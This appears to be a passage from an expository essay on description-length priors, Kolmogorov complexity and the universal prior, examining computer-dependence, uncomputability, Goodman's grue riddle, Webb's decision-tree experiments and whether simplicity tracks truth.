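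For Grünwald and Roos, a large value of v for some parameter means that the user will be "lucky", and get good results from a small sample, if the data fit that parameter. They don't treat v as a statement of belief, so a user may favour small sets of variables, hoping they predict well enough for now, while almost certain that a larger set would eventually do better. A Bayesian with the same weights would have to consider the small sets probable. But Grünwald and Roos concede that the choice of v "often contains a subjective element".

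By default, they use a constant v if it gives a finite complexity. Otherwise they set aside the first few observations and let v(θ) be the probability that θ assigns to those observations. For the normal mean, one observation is enough. This removes most of the discretion in choosing v, but the result then depends on how many observations the user sets aside and, if their order is arbitrary, on which come first.

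### Programs as codewords

The third remedy extends averaging to every code that a computer can decode. A *universal* computer can run the programs of any other computer if it first receives a suitable interpreter. Let U be a universal computer whose programs form a prefix-free set, so that U can detect where each program ends. The *prefix complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print the string x. Here a model is a string, such as the text of a procedure that calculates its probabilities.

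A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program can state the number and print that many zeros. Stating the number takes about 29 bits, and the printing instructions add a fixed amount. The results of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are only enough short programs to produce a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

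The *universal prior* m(x) is the sum of 2^-length over all programs that print x. It is the probability that U prints x if coin tosses supply its program. The sum of m(x) over all x is at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, and it is below 1 because some random programs run forever.

For ordinary codes, counting all of a model's codewords and counting only the shortest could give very different priors. For a universal computer, the *coding theorem* limits the difference:

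K(x) = -log m(x), to within a constant that doesn't depend on x

K(x) can't be less than -log m(x), because the shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum. To prove the other direction, we run all programs side by side and keep a running total, for each string, of the weights of the programs that have printed it. Whenever a string's total passes a new power of one half, 2^-j, we reserve a codeword of j + 1 bits for that string. The codewords reserved for x have a combined weight below m(x), so all the reserved codewords fit into one prefix-free code, and Pippenger's procedure can assign them as the requests arrive. The shortest codeword for x is at most 2 bits longer than -log m(x). A decoder for this code has a fixed length, and U can print x from the decoder followed by the codeword, so K(x) exceeds -log m(x) by at most a constant.

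The theorem applies to complete strings. Solomonoff's method predicts sequences that go on indefinitely, and Levin conjectured that the same relation holds for them. Gács disproved this, according to Vitányi and Li's *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008). For some sequences, the gap between the shortest program and the sum over all programs grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

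### The invariance theorem

K depends on the computer. Let V be another universal computer, and let i be an interpreter for V written for U, so that U produces the same output from i followed by p as V does from p alone. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then i followed by p prints x on U. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of i

An interpreter for U that runs on V gives the reverse inequality. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant c, the length of the longer interpreter, for every x. This is the *invariance theorem*. Putting i before a program for V gives a program for U with its weight multiplied by 2^-(length of i), so the two universal priors differ by at most a factor of 2^c.

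The same argument compares U with any code in this report. If a decoder for the code takes d bits, K(M) is at most L(M) + d for every model M. This is the guarantee for averaged codes, with the decoder's length in place of log m. Vitányi and Li call complexity and the universal prior "objective and absolute", meaning they are the same for all universal computers up to a constant.

### How much can a constant hide?

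An interpreter of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, about two lines of text. But if switching computers adds 1,000 bits to model A's shortest program and none to model B's, the odds shift against A by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. If the switch also shortens B's program, the factor can reach 2^2000. The simple formula for the galaxies had an advantage of just 10.3 bits over the Friedmann equation. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, it would take about 34,400 tosses, on average, for the evidence to overcome a 1,000-bit prior advantage for the fair-coin model.

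The constant has no upper limit either. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an example. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal computer gives s a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. A second computer prints s when its program is 0, and when its program is 1 followed by a program for the first computer, it runs that program. The second computer is also universal, because it can run every program for the first with one extra bit, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

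Whether the constant is harmless depends on which we fix first, the computers or the data. If we fix two computers and then collect more and more data, the difference per observation shrinks to zero. But if we choose the computers after fixing the data, Sterkenburg notes, the difference "can be literally anything". The bounded code differences in ordinary inference worked the same way, but there c was a few bits and the user could calculate it.

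In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) shows how the choice of programming language can affect a simple prediction. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but the second program can be shorter in a language with different basic operations. Neth compares this to Nelson Goodman's riddle, which asks why the green emeralds seen so far should support "all emeralds are green" rather than "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green if already observed and blue otherwise.

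*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the computer matters only for short sequences. It suggests putting existing knowledge, even all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is never short. This is sensible if the computer was chosen in good faith, since knowledge of physics would offset the bias of most strange languages. But the choice of computer can still matter because Müller's trick works for a sequence of any length. Someone could design a computer on which a one-bit program outputs all of science followed by an absurd prediction.

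The universal prior is easier to defend in the long run. Neth accepts that any two universal priors will almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate. Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error in the predicted chance of a 0 also still holds if the computer changes, but a 1,000-bit interpreter can raise the limit by about 347. That increase is negligible over a billion predictions, but it makes the limit useless for the 14 Saturday mornings.

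### Priors that make an agent fail

All of this assumes that the predictor does not affect the data. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a bad prior can lead it to act in ways that never collect the data that would correct the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward.

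A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. It puts half its weight on an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. In an example with rewards between 0 and 1, the ordinary mixture itself might keep a weight of 0.005.

The two parts of the prior start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the trap. While the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so the odds don't change. If it departs from the policy, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum reward. So AIXI follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.01, and never finds out that the trap doesn't exist.

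Under the dogmatic prior, ordinary programs become only seven or eight bits longer. That can be enough to fix an agent's behaviour permanently, even though ten extra bits hardly affected the Bayes mixture's predictions in earlier sections.

The policy can be very poor. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI then does worse than guessing at random. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI learns to predict the sequence. In another construction, the computer uses the first part of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all programs, the actions then make no difference, so an agent with a fixed lifetime has no reason to prefer one action to another.

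Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, and that it is optimal only relative to the chosen computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning and adds that more exploration can ease the problem. One such method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Exploration changes how the agent acts but not its prior. It can also be dangerous, since one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter describe must sometimes take actions that it calculates to be very harmful or dangerous.

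### Looking for a natural computer

The constructions of Müller and of Leike and Hutter look contrived, so one response is to rule out unnatural computers. Müller tried to do this mathematically. The second computer in his example can imitate the first with one extra bit, but the first needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because the program that does so must contain s. Perhaps unnatural computers are in general the ones that other computers need many extra bits to imitate.

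Müller defined a random walk over universal computers. After a universal computer reads one bit of input, it acts as a new computer on the remaining input, and this new computer may also be universal. Each step of the walk supplies a bit that leads to a universal computer, chosen at random if both bits do. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer became stable, those shares would serve as weights for averaging the computers' universal priors. This would give a single prior without anyone having to choose a computer.

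Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution. He constructed an infinite series of computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, and he compared the series to a computer virus. The walk has a positive probability of entering the series and never leaving it.

Restricting the walk to a smaller set of computers can give stable shares, but somebody must choose the set. Müller also found a more general obstacle. If a set of computers works, relabelling all their outputs, for example by exchanging the string s with a string of zeros, gives another set that works just as well and makes s simple. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will face the same ambiguity. The argument is persuasive for methods that depend only on how computers imitate one another, since relabelling leaves those relations intact.

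Another proposal is to fix a reference computer and accept only computers with short interpreters to and from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this "just pushes the choice" to the reference computer. The test may also accept a computer that produces the dogmatic prior, because the interpreters in both directions can be fairly short if that prior's policy is simple.

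### Nobody can compute K

Even with an agreed computer, no program can calculate K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program should be far shorter than a million bits. If it weren't, we could replace the million with a larger number, which would add only a few digits to the program. It would therefore print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

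One can approximate K from above by running more programs for longer and noting the shortest one that has printed x so far. But nobody can know in general when the search has finished, since a shorter program that prints x may still be running. Vitányi and Li say that practical work must use restricted classes of models and particular codes for them, which brings back the choices that K was supposed to remove.

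Neth argues that the two standard defences of the universal prior undermine each other. Its defenders answer objections about the choice of computer by saying that all universal priors converge, and objections about computability by saying that we can use approximations. The defences conflict because computable approximations needn't converge.

The reason is an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior, we can write a program that prints, at each step, the symbol to which the prior gives the lower probability. The prior gives each symbol of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first 1,000 symbols at most 2^-1000. Its predictions never come to fit the pattern, though a fixed program generates the whole sequence. Every computable prior fails on some sequence of this kind, and two approximations can fail on different ones. Neth cites a theorem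 by Nielsen and Stewart under which two such priors can, with positive probability, move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data.

One could accept only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns from the start. These would converge, but the universal prior was meant to avoid ruling out any computable pattern. Sterkenburg draws the stronger conclusion that there is no universal prediction method, because no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

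### When the ideal version agrees with Bayes

Vitányi and Li set these problems aside to ask whether description length would give the right answer if K were available. Their *ideal MDL* chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

K(H) + K(D|H)

where K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when the computer already has H. Ordinary two-part codes use -log P(D|H) for the second part. Ideal MDL compresses the data as far as any program can, and this turns out to cause trouble.

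Suppose 1,000 tosses all come up heads, and the two hypotheses are a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. The ordinary second part takes 1,000 bits under the fair coin and none under the other. But a program of roughly 17 bits plus a constant can print 1,000 heads whichever coin it is given. Both hypotheses are also simple, so their total description lengths under ideal MDL are about equal, while Bayes' rule overwhelmingly favours the coin that always lands heads.

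Vitányi and Li's *Fundamental Inequality* identifies when this can't happen. It requires the data to be *typical* of H, meaning that they have no regularity, detectable by any program, that H fails to account for. A thousand heads aren't typical of a fair coin. It also requires H to be typical of the prior P in the same sense. If both conditions hold, then

K(D|H) + K(H) - α ≤ -log P(D|H) - log P(H) ≤ K(D|H) + K(H)

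apart from constants. The quantity α is the complexity of the prior plus the complexity of the distribution that H gives to the data. If both are simple, α is small, and ideal MDL and Bayes' rule choose hypotheses with nearly the same posterior probability, provided that each chooses one that meets the conditions.

With the universal prior, every hypothesis is typical, so the condition on H is always met. If H is true, the data will very probably be typical of it, but no computation can confirm this in general. A search may find a regularity that H misses, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The condition on the data also excludes some true hypotheses. If a fair coin produced 1,000 heads in a row, ideal MDL restricted to hypotheses that meet the condition would choose the coin that always lands heads.

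The simplest way to avoid the difficulty is to use K only for the hypothesis and keep -log P(D|H) for the data. Vitányi and Li show that this is the same as applying Bayes' rule with the universal prior. This approach needs no condition on the data, but K(H) still depends on the choice of computer.

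## Is a model with a shorter code more likely to be true?

A description-length prior gives models with shorter codewords a higher prior probability by definition. This does little to show that those models are more likely to be true, because every prior is the description-length prior of some code. As Sterkenburg points out, any predictor therefore has a simplicity bias relative to the code that matches it. It remains an open question why anyone should trust the models that have short codewords in one particular code.

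Wallace's school trusts the prior probabilities derived from code lengths if the code expresses a reasonable belief about the subject. Rissanen and Grünwald treat code lengths as a tool for learning, which doesn't require believing that the world is simple. Defenders of the universal prior hold that simplicity itself makes a model more probable.

### Belief or tool

The MML school reads the prior literally. If one model's codeword is 10 bits shorter than another's, whoever wrote the code should be willing to bet on the first at 1,024 to 1 before seeing any data. The code must be reasonable for the domain as well as efficient. One can test this by working out what the code implies and asking an expert whether it is plausible. The flat code for 20 candidate variables implies an 88% probability that between 7 and 13 of them matter, so it fails if the expert sees no reason to be that sure. Wallace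 and Patrick's leaf code does better because people do expect the leaves of a useful decision tree to be fairly pure.

This reading is hard to defend when every model on the list is false. The five-coin code book gave the 3/4 coin a posterior probability of 0.62, though hardly anyone thinks a real coin's chance of heads is exactly 3/4. For a parameter, the MML school can reply that each entry in the code book stands for a range of values, but that reply doesn't extend to the form of a model. For example, an economist who fits a straight line to wages doesn't think the relation might be exactly straight.

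Grünwald sees it as an advantage of MDL that its procedures have a clear meaning whether or not a true model exists. Rissanen went further in his foreword to *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007), writing that the aim is "simply to find a good explanation of data". He admitted that many people find this view unpalatable.

A simple model can be useful even to someone who is certain that it's false. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.55. Estimating this chance as 1/2 gives a squared error of 0.0025 however many tosses there are. Using the observed proportion of heads gives an average squared error of 0.2475/n after n tosses, so the false model predicts better on average when n is below 99.

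A Bayesian can get the same benefit without giving the fair coin any special weight. A prior concentrated around 1/2 can act like 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails added to the data. After 20 tosses, the resulting estimate has an average squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0025 for always estimating 1/2 and 0.0124 for using the observed proportion. So good predictions from simple models don't show which reading is right.

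The readings allow different conclusions from the same result. Desmond didn't treat odds of 1,240 to 1 against the Friedmann equation as evidence against standard cosmology. That is sensible if the code is a tool, but then the prior behind those odds doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, and it's hard to see what the odds mean.

Anyone who treats a code for models as a tool also needs a way to choose the code. The first MDL papers proposed the one that minimises the total message length for the worst data, but this requires dividing up the models in a cumbersome way that isn't always feasible. Later MDL work uses luckiness functions, which still leave the user a choice. A user who favours some models because they seem likely to predict well in this domain is relying on something very close to a belief.

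### Must complex models eventually be less probable?

One argument for simplicity seems to require no beliefs about the world. The weights of an infinite list of models add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 models can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. If there are only finitely many models at each level of complexity, then beyond some level every model has a weight below 1/1,000. The same is true for any other positive threshold, so any model with a positive weight is more probable than all sufficiently complex models.

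The argument is valid and applies to every prior on an endless list of models arranged by increasing complexity. But it doesn't determine where "sufficiently complex" begins or how a prior ranks any particular models. The table shows three such priors, each of which continues in the same way and adds up to 1.

| Place in order of complexity | Simplest first | Neighbours swapped | Fifth model moved to the front |
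|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/64 |

The last column could just as well favour the billionth model, or any finite set of complex models. In the middle column, every second model is more probable than the simpler one before it, so there are infinitely many exceptions.

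A different reordering makes the more complex model more probable in most comparisons. Suppose we list the models from 9 down to 1, then from 99 down to 10, then from 999 down to 100, and so on, and give each model half the weight of the one before it. The weights still shrink towards zero, but if we pick two of the first 999,999 models at random, the more complex one is more probable about 82% of the time. This is because both numbers usually have six digits, and larger six-digit numbers come earlier in the list.

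It also doesn't follow that the truth is probably simple. A prior can put 99.9% of its weight on models after the millionth in the list, as long as it spreads that weight over enough of them. In many real problems the list of models is finite, so the argument doesn't apply. For example, the 2^20 subsets of 20 variables can have equal weights, or weights that increase with the size of the subset.

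The same argument works for any numbering of the models. If we numbered them by the date a scientist first proposed them, it would show that late proposals must eventually be improbable. To favour simple models in particular, we need a reason to list them in order of simplicity.

### Green, grue and the choice of words

The order also depends on the language that describes the models. Goodman's riddle of green and grue shows that a change of vocabulary can completely reverse it. An emerald is *early* if someone first observes it before 2050. It is *grue* if it is early and green, or not early and blue. It is *bleen* if it is early and blue, or not early and green.

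One language has the four symbols "green", "blue", "early" and "if", where "if" takes a condition and two colours. A second language has "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue". Each symbol takes 2 bits.

| Hypothesis | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green (2 bits) | if early, grue, otherwise bleen (8 bits) |
| All emeralds are grue | if early, green, otherwise blue (8 bits) | grue (2 bits) |

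The prior odds are 64 to 1 for green in the first language and 64 to 1 for grue in the second. A green emerald observed before 2050 fits both hypotheses equally well, so examining more of them doesn't change the odds. The two languages therefore lead to opposite predictions for 2050.

A speaker of the second language would use a date to define "green", as the table shows, so the date in our definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. Neth mentions that the choice of language also matters because someone has to turn emeralds or share prices into a string of bits before any computer can predict them, and there are many ways to do it.

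Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, summarises a general argument that Mario Bunge made in 1963. A theory's complexity depends entirely on the language used to express it, and it seems indefensible for the theory's acceptability to depend on that too. Even if the world is simple, an arbitrary language needn't describe it in short sentences. Webb adds that a rule covering ages 20 to 40 could also be written as two rules that meet at age 30. The longer version is just as accurate, because it means the same thing. A code can allow for this by adding up the weights of duplicate descriptions, but that doesn't help with green and grue, which mean different things.

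One reply is to fix the language before seeing the data. This prevents anyone from choosing a language to suit the data, and the Occam bound then holds for any code. After 1,000 green emeralds, it limits the error rate to 0.4% for a 2-bit rule and 0.9% for an 8-bit one, with 95% confidence. However, the bound covers only new objects from the same source as the sample. If all the sampled emeralds are early, it doesn't cover the later ones, and green and grue disagree only on those. Someone who fixed the second language in good faith would have the same guarantee and still predict that the later emeralds will be blue.

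A second reply is to use the language of a mature science. Goodman's own answer was similar, since he favoured words already used in many past predictions. The prior that Bartlett and colleagues trained on 161 scientific equations works this way, and it greatly reduced the odds against the Friedmann equation. I think this is the best reply for practical work because it uses evidence about which descriptions have been useful. But that evidence comes from the science's record, and the short codeword only stores it. The record also doesn't rule out grue, which has fitted every emerald so far. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a "most natural" computer "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

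The third reply is to accept that the prior is relative to a language. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes Solomonoff as saying that he long regarded the dependence on the computer as "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective choice of computer. In his later writings, Solomonoff treated this choice as an unavoidable way of putting in prior information. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic had inspired Solomonoff, also moved from a single measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis to a range of measures, one for each value of a parameter λ.

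A subjective Bayesian can accept this relativity to language without difficulty. Neth cites Leonard Savage, who wasn't troubled that honest people with different priors might go on disagreeing. But accepting it means giving up the hope that people with different languages could use code length to determine which of them is right.

### Bigger trees that predicted better

Webb directly tested the claim that if two classifiers give the same classifications on all the training data, the simpler one will usually be more accurate on new objects. Webb's program took decision trees grown by Quinlan's program C4.5 and added branches that didn't change the classification of any training object.

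The new branches went into regions that contained no training data. In Webb's illustration, C4.5 splits the objects on an attribute A and labels everything with A up to 5 as "plus", based on three plus objects. None of the three has a value above 5 on a second attribute, B, and all five objects that do are "minus". An object with A up to 5 and B above 5 therefore resembles the three plus objects on A and the five minus objects on B.

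The program compares such evidence by computing the estimate (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of similar objects and P is the number of them in the class in question. The estimate is 4/5 = 0.80 for plus and 6/7 ≈ 0.86 for minus, so the program adds a branch that labels the empty region minus.

Webb randomly split each of 13 data sets 100 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table shows some of the results for unpruned C4.5 trees.

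| Data set | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8 | 74.4 | 67 | 100 |
| Glass | 74.0 | 75.3 | 43 | 70 |
| Diabetes | 70.2 | 71.3 | 165 | 239 |
| Credit rating | 82.2 | 83.0 | 118 | 178 |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51 | 99.46 | 29 | 48 |

Webb also tested pruned trees, making 26 comparisons in all. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of them and fell significantly in two, both on the hypothyroid data. The trees typically grew by about half.

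The gains are small, but an ordinary tree code would count very heavily against the larger trees. On the diabetes data, the program added about 37 branches per tree. Each branch takes at least 7 bits: 1 for each of its two new nodes, 3 to name one of eight attributes, 1 for the class and at least 1 for the cut point. Although the larger tree predicted better, it is at least 259 bits longer and encodes the training data no better, so the odds against it under this code are about 10^78 to 1.

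Webb concludes that neither MDL nor MML with its usual default prior would add these branches, and that this casts doubt on both priors as guides to accuracy. (MML allows a separate prior for each problem, but Webb says that in practice people usually use a default.)

Webb acknowledges that the experiment tests one measure of size, the number of nodes in the written tree. Another code could make the same classifiers short. The extra branches follow mechanically from the original tree and the training data, so a receiver who has both could run Webb's program and add them. A code in which each codeword stands for the tree after this step would need no extra bits for the branches. But there would have to be a reason to choose that code. Webb's reason, that similar objects tend to belong to the same class, is the kind of belief about the domain that Wallace's school asks for.

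The comparison is also between single trees. Webb, in *Decision tree grafting*, later compared the benefit to that of *bagging*, which averages many trees grown on resampled data. If that comparison is right, the larger tree does better partly because it approximates an average, and a Bayesian who averaged many small trees might get the same gain. The results also don't favour complexity for its own sake, since on eight of the 13 data sets the program gave more accurate trees when it started from pruned trees than from unpruned ones.

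Earlier experiments had suggested that the answer depends on the problem. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, built every decision tree consistent with the training data. According to Webb, the smallest trees were less accurate than slightly larger ones on several artificial problems. Murphy then found that trees did well when they were similar in size to the tree that best described the true rule.

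Cullen Schaffer proved in 1994 that no preference beats any other when averaged over all possible learning problems. Webb accepts that real problems are different, because the people who set them up choose attributes that are relevant to the classes. This is a modest reason to prefer simple rules. Short rules often work because people have already chosen attributes that let the useful rules be short.

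### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Sterkenburg distinguishes a practical version, which is to prefer simple hypotheses because they are convenient, from an epistemic version, which is to prefer them because they are more likely to lead to the truth. Defenders of the universal prior usually mean the second. Hutter (2011) writes in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that simple explanations "have a higher chance of leading to correct predictions". *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, combines the razor with the principle, which it attributes to Epicurus, of keeping every explanation consistent with the data.

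Solomonoff's basic argument is that a random program on a universal computer is more likely to produce a simple hypothesis than a complex one. This is true of the computer, but it applies to nature only if nature resembles a computer running random programs. Even then, *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) finds that certain simple patterns can have a low probability if a more limited computable process generates the observations. A given simple hypothesis is still often more probable than a given complex one, but exceptions aren't rare.

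A more careful argument relies on Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Predictors based on the universal prior prefer compressible sequences, and they converge to the true probabilities whenever the source is *effective*, meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to lead to the truth in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg's objection, summed up in a 2018 thesis as "We got out what we put in", uses a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. The theorem shows that these predictors are exactly the Bayes mixtures over all effective sources, with effective weights. Substituting this description into the argument gives the much less impressive conclusion that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

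The proof of convergence requires every candidate source to have positive weight, but it doesn't require simple sources to have larger weights. Suppose a simple source has a weight of 2^-10 and a complex one has a weight of 2^-1000. The theorem limits the expected excess log loss to 10 bits if the simple source is true and 1,000 bits if the complex one is. Swapping the weights also swaps the limits, but the predictor still converges in both cases. The original weights give a lower limit only if the simple source is true, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

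Sterkenburg's thesis also considers that a defender might answer that every valid proof contains its conclusion in its premises, but can still be useful if it replaces an assumption with a more plausible one. The defender could argue that compressibility by a universal computer is a natural and fully general idea of simplicity, since any usable description needs a decoder and any decoder is a program. This argument has some force, but someone must still choose the computer, and the invariance theorem bounds the effect of that choice only by a constant, which can be arbitrarily large.

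As Sterkenburg says, the objection largely does not apply to ordinary MDL. Effective computability plays no special part in MDL, and modern MDL measures the complexity of a whole model class.

Neth adds that even if universal priors agree in the long run, this gives no reason to predict green over grue after seeing any finite number of emeralds. In reply to the earlier dilemma about computable approximations, a defender might say that the uncomputable prior expresses their real beliefs and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold such a prior, but doubts that a physical agent can represent or act on one.

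Sterkenburg adds that the advice to "approximate the universal prior" is almost empty. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal computer and set a running-time limit so that the predictor counts as an approximation. The advice then amounts roughly to including as many hypotheses as possible.

Sterkenburg applies this to a recent result about neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) set the parameters of small networks at random and looked at which yes-or-no functions they computed. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^-K, where K is its complexity as measured by a common file-compression method. Mingard and colleagues suggested a link to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doesn't think the universal prior is needed to explain it. The networks favour functions with short descriptions under one particular code, and researchers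 still have to find out which kinds of data suit that code.
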